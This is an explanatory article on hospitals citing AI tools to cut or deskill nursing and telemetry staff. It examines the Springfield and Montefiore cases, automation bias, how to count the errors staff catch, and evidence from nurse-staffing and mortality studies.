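# When AI assistance is used to justify replacing skilled staff: judging what happens to human error-catching

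## How AI assistance comes to replace the people who catch its errors

Human oversight of an automated system means people checking what the system does, with the knowledge, time and authority to correct it. In hospitals, staff do much of this checking without it appearing in their job titles. For example, a nurse reading a chart for one purpose may notice an unrelated error, and a technician monitoring heart rhythms may see that an alarm makes no sense for that patient and call the ward. Some hospitals that buy AI tools cite them as a reason to employ fewer of these staff, or staff with less training. Managers and unions disagree about whether this makes patients safer, and much of their disagreement is about errors that nobody has counted.

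### Two hospitals in 2026

Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center, in south-west Ohio, is phasing out its telemetry technicians, who watch many patients' heart rhythms on a remote screen and alert nurses when one changes. Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, reported in late November that dozens of technicians would lose their jobs. The hospital's spokesperson described the change as an upgrade of its monitoring equipment that would send live data straight to bedside staff and help them respond to patients more directly. The term "AI" comes from Wilkins, and the hospital's quoted statements do not make clear what kind of software is involved. A health-care union, SEIU District 1199, said only that it was meeting administrators to decide what happens to the workers. A member of the public who had talked to several nurses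 while visiting a relative predicted that nurses would end up with more work.

*Telemetry Tech*, Mercy Health's advertisement for the Springfield job, lists the duties as interpreting cardiac monitors accurately, reporting changes in rhythm, documenting patient data under a nurse's supervision, fetching supplies, carrying specimens and passing messages. Recruits must pass a heart-rhythm test within three attempts. The listed duty closest to error-catching is escalating issues through the chain of command. The list doesn't include spotting a faulty signal or noticing that a colleague has missed an alert, though someone who reads rhythms all shift has chances to do both.

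The other case is Montefiore, a hospital group in the Bronx, New York, which in July laid off the 12 registered nurses who made up its utilization review department. Utilization review means showing an insurer that a patient's care is medically necessary and covered, so that the hospital gets paid. According to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026), the nurses received letters on 28 May giving them 45 days' notice. When they had returned from a 41-day strike in February, they had found a new tool from the company Datavant in their workflow. The tool shortens the process of sending patient information to insurers. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that the nurses thought the tool was meant to clear the backlog from the strike, but managers told them to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal.

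The union and the hospital disagree about what replaced them. The New York State Nurses Association says AI did. Montefiore says that is "inaccurate and misleading" and calls the software a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Ajita Mathew, a nurse with 20 years at the hospital, told the Bronx Times that managers had said someone would click the relevant items in a patient's chart and send them to the insurer, but that nobody had made clear whether this would be a nurse or a machine. *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026) explains that the strike had won a contract clause requiring Montefiore to meet the union if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing. The nurses have filed a grievance because no such meeting took place. Executives answer that they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause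 may not apply.

### The argument in steps

Critics of both decisions rely on roughly the same chain of reasoning:

1. A tool does part of a job.
2. Managers conclude that the job now needs fewer people, or people with less training.
3. The people who go had also been catching errors, the tool's and their colleagues', which nobody recorded.
4. Those errors now get through.

The first two steps fairly describe what happened at Springfield, and at Montefiore if the union's account is accurate. The third is harder to establish. The *catch rate* is the share of errors that someone notices and corrects before they cause harm, and a caught error usually leaves no injury and often no report. A hospital can therefore lower its catch rate considerably without the drop showing in any of its figures.

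Still, a benefit that nobody recorded may never have existed. If Montefiore is right that the work was paperwork, the 12 nurses had few clinical errors to catch. But one of them, Marilyn Shuler, described complex discussions about medication changes and discharge planning, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). Her account comes from someone who lost her job, but it is also the only description of the work from a person who did it for six years. There is no evidence yet on the fourth step. In the press accounts, neither side at either hospital gives a count of errors before or after.

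### Who notices what on a ward

*Registered nurses* hold the full professional licence. They assess patients, give drugs and decide when to call a doctor. *Practical nurses* train for about a year and usually work under a registered nurse's direction. *Nursing assistants* (healthcare assistants in British hospitals) have little formal training. They wash, feed and move patients and take routine measurements. *Telemetry technicians* need even less nursing background; Mercy Health preferred a nursing-assistant certificate but did not require one. The *skill mix* is the proportion of a nursing team who are registered nurses. A hospital can lower it without cutting headcount by hiring an assistant each time a registered nurse leaves.

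The newer job title *virtual nurse* causes confusion because it refers to a registered nurse who works with hospital patients remotely by video, not to software. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a night shift involving both kinds, worked by a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. A virtual nurse whose name she never learns sends her to a patient at risk of falling. An "AI nurse" on a screen handles discharges but cannot understand one patient's accent. In between, she checks AI-written chart summaries for mistakes and suggests corrections. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often give nurses this sort of work with no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake.

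Staff need more than training to catch an error. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* describes how Adam Hart was working in an emergency room in Henderson, Nevada, when the computer flagged a new patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. Hart examined the patient and realised that the man was on dialysis, which made that much fluid dangerous. Hart told the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol. The patient got a slow infusion instead only after a nearby physician stepped in.

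The flag may well have been correct, but the treatment the rules then required was wrong for this patient. Hart knew enough to see that and was close enough to look, but he lacked the authority to act on it. If the physician had been elsewhere, his catch might not have helped the patient. A team's *error-catching capacity* therefore depends on its numbers, training, attention and authority together. The need for authority also explains why National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, campaigns to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice.

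People can stop paying attention even when everything else needed to catch errors is in place. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. On a telemetry ward, a nurse might act on an alarm without looking at the patient. Silence is probably more dangerous, because staff come to assume that no alarm means no problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's decision when they see it before forming their own.

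### Three ways to lose the capacity

Removing people is the obvious way, and both hospitals took it. It happens on a known date and shows in the payroll.

*Deskilling* is slower. The staff stay, but the machine does the work, and their skill fades for lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is even slower. Newcomers train alongside the machine and never acquire the skill, which nobody may notice until the older staff retire. Joe-Ann Fergus, executive director of the Massachusetts Nurses Association, told Truthdig that the earlier in their careers clinicians encounter AI, the higher their risk, and that when a system goes down nobody will know how to read the images. She was in a contract fight with a hospital network at the time and gave no figures. Mitchell and colleagues make the same prediction from the research literature, where measurements of fading skill are still recent.

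The reasoning behind both worries is more than forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about the control of industrial processes. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

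Even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over from an automated system requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the process, and someone who only watches loses both. Operators also take over when conditions are abnormal, which demands more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. She also saw that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would not have.

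Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper and Bainbridge's was a five-page argument, so neither establishes how large the effect is in a hospital. Bainbridge also assumed that the plant operator would still be there, whereas the hospital at Springfield is removing the dedicated watcher and giving the watching to bedside nurses who have other things to do.

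### Addition and substitution

In a hospital, *addition* means bringing in a technology or a remote expert while keeping the existing staff. *Substitution* means removing skilled staff, or replacing them with less-trained staff, because the technology is said to cover the difference. Heart-rhythm monitoring also has examples of addition. In April 2023 Saint Joseph Hospital began sending its telemetry to technicians in Phoenix, Arizona, who notify the hospital's nurses of abnormal rhythms. CommonSpirit, its parent organisation, presents the technicians as off-site help for an on-site team. Cleveland Clinic introduced software that lets nurses review the rhythm strips of their four or five patients in about ten minutes, while technicians in a central unit keep watching round the clock.

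Evidence about adding an AI tool to a team of skilled staff can mislead badly when someone uses it to justify replacing the staff. As an invented example, suppose 100 errors arise on a ward in a month and the staff alone catch 60. A tool catches 70, including 45 of the 60 the staff catch, so together they catch 85. The tool also makes 20 errors of its own, and the staff, if present, catch 12 of those.

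| Arrangement | Ward's errors that get through | Tool's errors that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Staff and tool | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Tool alone | 30 | 20 | 50 |

A trial comparing staff alone with staff plus tool would find that errors fell from 40 to 23. A manager could accurately cite that result to support a plan that removes the staff and raises errors to 50. But if the tool made only five errors of its own, the ward without staff would let 35 through, fewer than the 40 that staff let through alone. In practice, substitution seldom removes all the staff, and automation bias may lead staff to check less carefully once the tool is there. Whether substitution reduces errors therefore depends on quantities that a hospital has to measure, and they can't be taken from a study in which all the staff stayed.

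Within six months, Montefiore went from using Datavant to assist its nurses to using it to replace them. Any record of performance between February and July reflects the tool working alongside 12 experienced nurses who could correct its errors. A successful pilot of this kind is therefore weak evidence for laying off the staff who took part.

### The case for replacing staff

Bainbridge's point about vigilance applies to the technician as much as to the person supervising the machine. Watching dozens of mostly normal heart rhythms for a whole shift is close to the task she thought people could not do well. If software does it better, keeping a technician on the task for the sake of oversight could lead to avoidable deaths. How well technicians and automated monitors perform has to be judged from telemetry studies, not from Bainbridge's general argument.

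AI may also find what clinicians overlook. Mercy (2026), a hospital system separate from Mercy Health in Ohio, announced more than 50,000 findings from its work with the imaging-AI company Aidoc, including an unexpected blood clot in a patient's lungs. Scientific American describes a tool at Stanford Medicine that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's records in ordinary language. It found buried information that helped a team, including six pathologists, reach a definitive cancer diagnosis. These are real gains, but we can't tell from Mercy's count how many of the findings doctors would have made without AI. In both places, the technology was helping clinicians who still worked there.

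A shortage of nurses is another argument for using AI tools. Euronews cites an estimate that more than 100,000 nurses left the US workforce during the pandemic, and a government projection of over 190,000 openings a year through 2032. If a post would otherwise stay empty, the tool should be compared with having no nurse at all, and it may be much better than that. Wells and Park call the shortage a myth and point out that health care leads US job growth. We can learn little about a particular ward from either set of national figures. The shortage argument is weaker for the two hospitals in any case, because both removed people who were already doing the work.

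The most obvious reason is cost. Hippocratic AI, which sells AI assistants to hospitals, at first advertised them at $9 an hour, compared with about $40 for a registered nurse, but has since dropped the comparison. Saving money isn't wrong in itself, and a hospital that spent a technician's wages on more registered nurses at the bedside might well catch more errors than before. In the statements the press has quoted, neither Mercy Health nor Montefiore has promised to do this.

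## List the errors that present staff catch and count them

Before a hospital replaces staff, it needs to know which errors they catch and how many, and the best time to find out is while they still work there. The number is hard to find, whether for one hospital or a whole country. *Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (2018) estimated that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year, 72% of them with little or no potential for harm. The researchers thought it likely that staff pick up many errors before they reach a patient, "but we do not know how many".

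### Follow one task from order to patient

An assessor can find the checking that job descriptions leave out by following real examples of one task from start to finish, including some at night and at weekends. At each point where someone handles the task, the assessor records who could notice a mistake, what that person knows, whether the software has the same information, and whether the person can stop the work. It also helps to ask staff what they last caught at that point. If nobody can remember anything, there may be little error-catching to lose there.

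Drug orders make a good first task because researchers have studied them closely. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) divides the path of a hospital drug into four steps. The mistakes in this table come from the paper's examples, and the other columns show what a hospital might record for each one.

| Step | Mistake | Who could notice | What they would need to know |
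|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | Morphine for a patient whose bowel has stopped working | Nurse or pharmacist | The patient's condition today |
| Someone copies the order onto the drug chart | A drug due every eight hours becomes one due every six | Nurse comparing the copy with the order | What the doctor intended |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | One antibiotic in place of another | Nurse receiving it | What the patient is taking, and why |
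| Nurse gives the drug | A blood-pressure drug when the pressure is already low | The nurse, if she looks first | The latest reading |

Software now holds some of this information. Leape and colleagues thought computers would probably check doses most efficiently, and one of their hospitals had just installed a system that compared every order with the patient's recorded allergies. For a staffing decision, the important rows are those where the person has information the software lacks. Adam Hart, the emergency nurse in Nevada, examined his patient and learned that he was on dialysis.

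*Strategies used by critical care nurses* lists eight ways of identifying errors that nurses described in focus groups. Several rely on information a hospital could put into a computer, such as its policies or the plan of care. Knowing the patient and "knowing the 'players'" are harder to write down. A nurse may read an odd order differently if she knows that the doctor who signed it started on Monday. The nurses also named nine ways of interrupting or correcting an error, including persevering and being physically present, so the record should show what happened after someone noticed the error.

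The same method works for the two hospitals cutting staff. At Springfield, the path would run from the electrodes on a patient's chest, through the technician's screen and the phone call, to whoever reaches the bedside. At Montefiore, it would run from the chart to the insurer. There it would be useful to record how often a reviewer found a medication change or discharge plan that didn't fit the rest of the chart, and whether she told anyone on the ward.

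### Count catches against all the errors

A list of catches shows that staff catch errors. To calculate a catch rate, a hospital also needs to know how many errors nobody caught, and most of the research on nurses is weak on this point.

Leape and colleagues came closer than most. For six months in 1993, nurse investigators visited 11 units in two Boston teaching hospitals at least daily. They read every patient's record and asked staff to report incidents. Peers from the same profession then interviewed the people involved. The study found 334 errors, counting only those that had injured a patient or could have done so.

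| Step where the error arose | Errors found | Intercepted before reaching the patient | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Copying and verifying | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Giving the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| All steps | 334 | 91 | 27% |

Nurses made 86% of the interceptions and pharmacists 12%. People often misread the nurses' figure, which is their share of the errors that somebody stopped and excludes the 243 that nobody stopped. Even Cho, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, compared it with their own nurses' interception rate of 93%, as though the two measured the same thing. A fairer figure from the Boston data is 43%, the share of errors arising before the last step that staff intercepted (89 of 208).

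Nurses were well placed to catch other people's mistakes because they give the drug, which is the last step. Usually nobody checks the nurse's work at that point, so nurses had almost no one to catch their own mistakes.

The Boston figures could understate or overstate the share of errors that staff caught. If a nurse questioned a telephone order and the doctor changed it before she wrote it down, no record existed, so Leape and colleagues thought the true interception rate might be considerably higher. But the investigators surely missed some errors that nobody caught, which would make the true rate lower. An overdose that a doctor ordered, a pharmacist dispensed and a nurse gave also counted as three errors, so the table does not give a reliable catch rate for any one profession. Staff also wrote most of the orders by hand.

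Observing nurses at work reveals catches that are never recorded. In 150 hours of observation in a ten-bed coronary care unit, Rothschild and colleagues saw nurses recover 86 errors, about one every hour and three-quarters (*Recovery from medical errors*, 2006). Routine incident reports and reports the researchers asked for brought the total to 142. Nurses stopped 69% of these errors before they reached the patient, and corrected another 13% after they reached the patient but before they caused harm. The study shows that nurses in such a unit catch errors throughout the day, but it doesn't show what share they missed, because the sample included only errors that somebody had recovered.

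Rogers and colleagues asked 502 critical care nurses to keep logbooks for 28 days, according to *Registered nurses are key to detecting, correcting, and preventing medical errors*, a US government summary of their 2008 paper. The nurses recorded 367 errors and had caught only 43 of them, 12%, before they reached the patient. The logbooks included errors that reached patients, which is one reason the share is so much lower than 69%. The logbooks probably also missed many errors. More than 300 of the nurses recorded none in four weeks, which is hard to believe given what observers saw in the coronary unit.

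In the best design, someone other than the staff looks for the errors. In *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), Westbrook, Li and colleagues audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney teaching hospitals and found 12,567 prescribing errors, of which 539 were likely to lead to harm. They then searched the same records for signs that staff had noticed the errors. Staff had detected 118 of the 539 (22%) and reported seven to the incident system.

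A manager who relied on incident reports would have seen seven catches, while the auditors found 118. Report counts can even mislead about which hospital has more errors, since the hospital that filed more reports had fewer prescribing errors. *What are incident reports telling us?*, a summary for ISQua, an international health-care quality society, acknowledges that staff may have caught some errors without noting it in the patient's record, so the 22% is probably too low. An audit and a few weeks of observation together would cover much of what each misses alone.

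Searching electronic records is a cheaper way to find some unreported catches. IVTeam's *Prescribing errors in electronic health records* describes how Devin and colleagues (2022) searched the logs of an Irish maternity hospital for orders that someone had withdrawn and re-entered, then interviewed the prescribers to confirm that each had been a mistake. A hospital could use the same interviews to ask who spotted each mistake, since the prescriber may have noticed it unaided or a nurse may have phoned about it.

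More recently, Cohen and colleagues analysed 288 near misses that intensive care staff at Cedars-Sinai, in Los Angeles, had reported in 2024. According to *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds ICU Nurses + Barcode Scanners Help Prevent Potential Patient Harm*, nurses accounted for 41% of the catches and barcode scanners, which compare the drug with the patient's wristband and order, for 31%. In 15%, nobody could tell what had stopped the error. These percentages are again shares of the errors caught, not of all errors made, and they cover only catches that staff reported. Still, scanners are used at the bedside, where the Boston hospitals stopped only two errors in 126, so this is good evidence that a machine operated by a nurse can catch errors at a step where people alone caught few.

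### Separate the hard errors from the easy ones

Cho and colleagues studied two surgical intensive care units in a Korean hospital where doctors already entered orders by computer. They found 360 errors in 534 prescriptions and counted 339 that nurses intercepted, which makes human checking look very effective.

But 337 of the errors were missing information, most often whether to give the drug by vein or another route, and nurses could usually find it in the unit's protocol. Only 23 orders were unclear or contradictory. In eight of those, nurses gave an overdose of the diuretic furosemide, and the observers saw no one check with a doctor. In ten more, the nurse followed the protocol, which the study counted as an interception, but the drug was still given wrongly. Nurses handled the other five safely.

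If the computer had rejected incomplete orders, the 337 easy errors would have been prevented. The nurses' catch rate, after correcting for those ten, would have dropped from 91% to 22% without anyone becoming less careful, and errors reaching patients would have fallen from 31 to 18. So a lower catch rate after a hospital installs software does not prove harm, and a high rate beforehand may be a poor measure of how well staff catch the errors that matter. Hospitals should calculate the catch rate separately for each kind of error and each level of severity.

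A few catches can matter a lot if the errors are severe. Dykes, Rothschild and Hurley (2010) surveyed nurses for *Medical errors recovered by critical care nurses*, and those nurses rated nearly a quarter of the errors they had helped to stop as potentially lethal. The nurses were judging their own catches, so the fraction may be too high. Even if the true fraction is half that, a count that gives a missing route of administration the same weight as a tenfold overdose is useless for deciding which staff can be let go.

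### Include what nurses notice by watching

Staff also notice when patients are getting worse, even if there was no wrong order or wrong drug. For example, a nurse checks on a patient after surgery, finds him more confused than he was an hour ago, and calls a doctor. Nurses call this *surveillance*, which means observing a patient repeatedly, comparing what they see with what they expected, and acting on the difference. It is hard to audit because when a patient gets help early, there may be no sign that anything was about to go wrong.

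Researchers often use the *failure to rescue* rate instead, which is the share of patients with a treatable complication who die. The reasoning is that complications happen even in good hospitals, but a ward with enough skilled people will notice bleeding or infection sooner, and fewer of those patients will die. Studies of nurse staffing and mortality rely heavily on this measure.

The death rate among patients with complications measures how well staff catch problems only indirectly. For a patient to survive, someone has to notice the change in their condition and understand it, a doctor has to come, and the treatment has to work. A ward with excellent nurses and a slow surgical team could have a poor rate. The rate also depends on how sick the patients were and how thoroughly the hospital records complications. If a hospital starts recording mild ones, its rate will improve with no change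 in deaths.

The failure-to-rescue rate can also get worse when staff catch more errors. In an invented hospital, 200 patients a year have complications and 20 of them die, a rate of 10%. Nurses then start to stop more drug errors before they do any damage, which prevents 60 complications, mostly mild, and one death. Now 19 of 140 patients die, so the rate rises to 13.6% and the hospital looks worse even though fewer people died. Failure to rescue is useful as a warning across many wards, but it cannot replace a count of the errors that staff on one ward notice.

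### Calculate how many errors would get through

With a count of errors and a count of catches, the arithmetic is short:

**missed errors = cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

A case can be a prescription, a scan or a patient's stay, as long as the same unit is used throughout. The error rate is the share of cases that contain an error before anyone checks them.

Suppose a department handles 10,000 cases a year. Errors arise in 2% of them and staff catch 80%, so 40 of the 200 errors get through. The department then buys an AI tool that halves the error rate to 1%, and cuts staff. The remaining staff catch only 50%, so 50 of the 100 errors get through. Missed errors have risen from 0.4% to 0.5% of cases, even though the tool does halve the error rate.

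The break-even catch rate in this example is 60%, at which 40 errors get through, as before. For no more errors to get through than before, the new catch rate has to be at least 1 − (old error rate ÷ new error rate) × (1 − old catch rate). The more errors staff catch now, the less their catch rate can fall. If they catch 95%, halving the error rate allows the catch rate to fall only to 90%.

The formula can also support the cut. If staff catch only 22% of errors, as in the Sydney audit, a tool that halved the error rate would reduce missed errors from 1.56% of cases to 1%, even if nobody caught any errors afterwards. Anyone defending a post on safety grounds should find out which of these situations the ward is in. The new error rate should also exclude errors that the departing staff would have made themselves.

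An auditor needs roughly 92 errors to estimate a catch rate near 60% to within ten percentage points either way. If 1% of cases contain an error, finding that many means reading about 9,200 cases. This is one reason to plant known errors in a seeded-error test instead of waiting for real ones.

### Don't multiply the miss rates of checks that depend on each other

A proposal to cut staff often points to the checks that will remain. If the software misses 20% of errors and the remaining nurse misses 20%, then together, the argument goes, they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. This is correct only if the two checks are independent, meaning that the nurse is just as likely to catch an error the software missed as any other error. The calculation that always holds is:

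**share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses**

When two checks share a blind spot, they miss more errors together than multiplying their miss rates predicts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 errors come from a wrong body weight in the patient's record, which neither the software nor the nurse can detect because both work from that record. Each also independently misses 100 of the other 900, for a miss rate of 20% when tested alone. Together they miss about 111 errors, while multiplying their miss rates predicts 40. Someone who saw the patient might have caught many of the 100 that someone reading the same record in another building would miss.

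Relying on another check does similar damage. If the software misses 20% of errors, and automation bias means that a nurse who catches 80% of errors working alone catches only 40% of the ones it misses, 12% get through.

The Boston hospital's checks for drug allergies had both weaknesses. Staff were supposed to check every order for allergies when copying it, dispensing the drug and giving it. But the person preparing the order sheet rarely wrote the allergies at the top, and the pharmacists knew only about allergies that appeared in the orders, so when the first check failed, they lacked the information they needed for the second. About one in three dangerous orders got through, whereas three independent checks that each caught only half of them would have let through one in eight.

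*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) is the largest direct test of a second human check. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, where policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of them. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases. In 3,296, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the answer to a calculation. Where policy required it, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors, and each check took more than six minutes.

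Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when they didn't have to, and the odds of an error in those doses were 29% lower. Perhaps they paid more attention because they had a reason to check, though nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general. With so few independent checks to study, the research can't show that an independent check would fail to reduce errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, and their quality varied widely.

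Simulations show that a second checker may add little when staff are in a hurry. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs remained when two nurses did their double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that contained the error. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* that this can happen because each checker leaves responsibility to the other, or because junior nurses hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

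A nurse who reads an AI-written summary before opening the chart is also primed, and a hospital shouldn't assume she will catch errors at the same rate as when she read the chart without a summary. Pairing staff in different roles may help. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise with planted hazards, nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates, while physicians more often spotted a documented allergy.

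A second check's contribution is the number of errors it caught that the first check missed. Similarly, the effect of removing a person can be estimated by counting the errors that only she caught and that nobody after her would have stopped. The formula should use this count, which will be smaller than her total catches, sometimes much smaller.

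## Estimate what fewer or less-trained nurses would miss

Few hospitals have counted the errors their staff catch, so anyone judging a proposal usually has to use an estimate from elsewhere. Most estimates come from studies of nurse staffing, which compare how many patients die when a hospital or ward has more or fewer registered nurses, or has assistants in their place. These studies count deaths, not errors, so a nurse who overlooks an early sign of infection affects the results only if the patient dies.

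Studies of replacing nurses with nursing assistants mostly compare one hospital with another, which is weak evidence of cause. Studies with stronger designs mostly look at days when a ward happens to be short of staff, which is different from permanently changing who works there.

### Replacing nurses with assistants

*Nursing skill mix in European hospitals* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2016) combined hospital records with a survey of nurses in Belgium, England, Finland, Ireland, Spain and Switzerland. The records covered the outcomes of 275,519 patients aged 50 or over who had common operations in 188 hospitals. The nurses reported how many patients, and how many staff of each grade, were on the ward during their last shift. The researchers used these answers to calculate each hospital's share of professional nurses, the European equivalent of registered nurses. The share averaged 66%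 and ranged from 41% to 87%.

The odds of death, meaning the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive, were 11% lower in hospitals where that share was 10 points higher (odds ratio 0.89). The researchers adjusted for the patients' age, operation and other illnesses, and for the hospital's size and technology. They also adjusted for the total number of nursing staff, so they were comparing teams of the same size with different training.

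The result is easier to use as a number of deaths. In the average hospital, 12.8 of every 1,000 patients died, so the odds of death were 12.8 ÷ 987.2, or 0.01297. A 10-point fall in the share of professional nurses divides the odds by 0.89, giving 0.01457, which is 14.4 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 1.6 more than in the average hospital.

Aiken and colleagues also estimate that substituting one nursing assistant for one professional nurse for every 25 patients is associated with 21% higher odds of dying. No hospital in the study made this change. The researchers calculated the figure from the average ward, which had six nursing staff for 25 patients, four of them professional nurses. Replacing one of the four lowers the professional share from 66.7% to 50%. That is a fall of 16.7 points, so they applied the effect of a 10-point fall 1.67 times: (1 ÷ 0.89)^1.667 = 1.21. Because the staffing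 figure is an average for a whole hospital, the 21% applies to a hospital that replaces a quarter of its professional nurses.

| Share of professional nurses | Odds of death multiplied by | Deaths per 1,000 patients | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hospital | 1 | 12.8 | |
| 10 points lower | 1.12 | 14.4 | 13.1 to 15.9 |
| One nurse in four replaced by an assistant | 1.21 | 15.5 | 13.2 to 18.5 |

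A US study had similar results. Danford (2024) reports in *Study* that Lasater and colleagues analysed 2,676 hospitals and nearly 6.6 million patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They projected that if every hospital cut its share of registered nurses by 10 percentage points, 10,947 more patients would die each year and 5,207 more would have an avoidable readmission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). If the 6.6 million patients cover about one year, that is 1.7 more deaths per 1,000 patients, close to the European figure. HealthDay's *Cutting Proportion of RNs on Care Teams Tied to Worse Outcomes* (2024) adds that the harm appeared even when total nursing hours stayed the same.

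Lasater was arguing against "team nursing", in which a few registered nurses supervise lower-paid workers. In a press release from Wolters Kluwer (2024), the journal's publisher, she calls it a substitution of those workers for registered nurses. Patrician and Dick, in an editorial in the same issue, *There's No Substitute for Adequate Registered Nurse Staffing*, agree about substitution but are less sure about teams. They say that a team could extend a registered nurse's work if the hospital employs enough staff of every grade, trains nurses to delegate, and doesn't ask new nurses to lead. A hospital that adopts team nursing to cut its wage bill will struggle to do all this.

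AONL, an organisation of US nurse leaders, defends teams that include virtual nurses. Replying to an article that favoured mandatory staffing ratios, it called ratios too narrow a measure because they overlook clinicians' expertise, how sick the patients are, and how the team works. The point about expertise is fair, but it gives little support for replacing experienced nurses with assistants.

### Why hospitals with more nurses might do better anyway

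A hospital that can afford more registered nurses may also have better surgeons, newer equipment and quicker laboratories. If these save lives, comparing hospitals will overstate the nurses' effect. Aiken and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, including whether a hospital trained doctors and whether it could do open-heart surgery or major transplants. They left the quality of the nurses' working environment out of the analysis of deaths because it was not significantly associated with deaths. They had no comparable data on doctors, but they point out that in other research doctors and nurses were each independently associated with deaths.

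Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, warn that studies of a single profession may overestimate its effect. *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality*, a study of 137 English hospital trusts, gives grounds for that worry. Once the researchers included doctors and support workers, the link between nurse staffing and deaths was no longer statistically significant, though the link for doctors was. But in a smaller group of trusts with figures for nurses actually working on the wards, higher nurse staffing was associated with fewer deaths, so the trust-wide numbers may have been too crude to show the link.

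The European study's timing is another weakness. The nurses described shifts in 2009 and 2010, but the deaths came from records for 2007 to 2009, so for many patients the researchers measured staffing after the outcome. This matters little if hospitals' staffing changes slowly, but it means the study can't show that a change in staffing came before a change in deaths.

In *Nursing skill mix and patient outcomes*, an editorial on the European study, Needleman adds that a nurse asked to recall everyone on the ward may get the numbers wrong, especially when patients and staff come and go during a shift. The assistants' training also differed between countries. He wanted to see results for each country separately, but still judged the study solid.

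Differences between patients can distort the results in either direction. Staffing will look less useful than it is if managers send extra nurses to the sickest patients, and more useful than it is if very sick patients use up the available nursing time. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in Catalonia, reports that the risk of death was 59% lower where the available nursing hours met more than 90% of the patients' needs. Sicker patients need more hours, so the same staff cover a smaller share of the need. They are also more likely to die whatever the staffing, so differences in illness probably explain some of the 59%.

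Not every review finds a clear pattern. *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death?* found 16 studies of registered-nurse staffing and deaths in hospital. Eight showed no significant association, three showed one, and five were mixed. The review also found that skill mix was unrelated to deaths in hospital. But a non-significant result often means that the study was too small. Researchers need more than 80,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a difference as small as 12.8 versus 14.4 deaths per 1,000. In *A quantitative systematic review of the association between nurse skill mix*, Twigg, Kutzer and colleagues (2019) looked for agreement among at least 75% of the studies with significant results. This rule leaves out null results, so it is more likely to show an association.

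Many of the studies also share researchers. According to *The Association between the Mental Health Nurse-to-Registered Nurse Ratio and Patient Outcomes*, a review that criticises these methods, 15 of 20 studies of nurses' education and patient outcomes came from an overlapping group of researchers using much the same approach. The newer studies overlap in a similar way, with Peter Griffiths of the University of Southampton an author of the European study and of most of the English and Japanese work below. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but ten papers from connected teams are weaker evidence than ten from independent teams.

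### Comparing a ward with itself

Researchers can remove many of these differences by comparing the same ward on well-staffed and short-staffed days. The building, the specialty and the usual doctors stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in deaths.

Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, estimated the effect of lower nurse staffing on 138,133 patients across 32 wards of one English hospital trust. For each of a patient's first five days, they compared the hours of registered-nurse care per patient with the ward's average. Each day below the average raised the hazard of death (the rate at which patients die at a given point in their stay) by 3%, and each extra hour of registered-nurse care per patient lowered it by 3%.

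They also looked for other explanations. Patients weren't sicker on arrival when staffing was low, judging by their diagnosis, age and first vital signs. Adjusting for weekends, when other professions may also be short-staffed, made little difference. Influenza didn't explain the deaths either, because among patients who died, it was slightly less common in those who had experienced low staffing.

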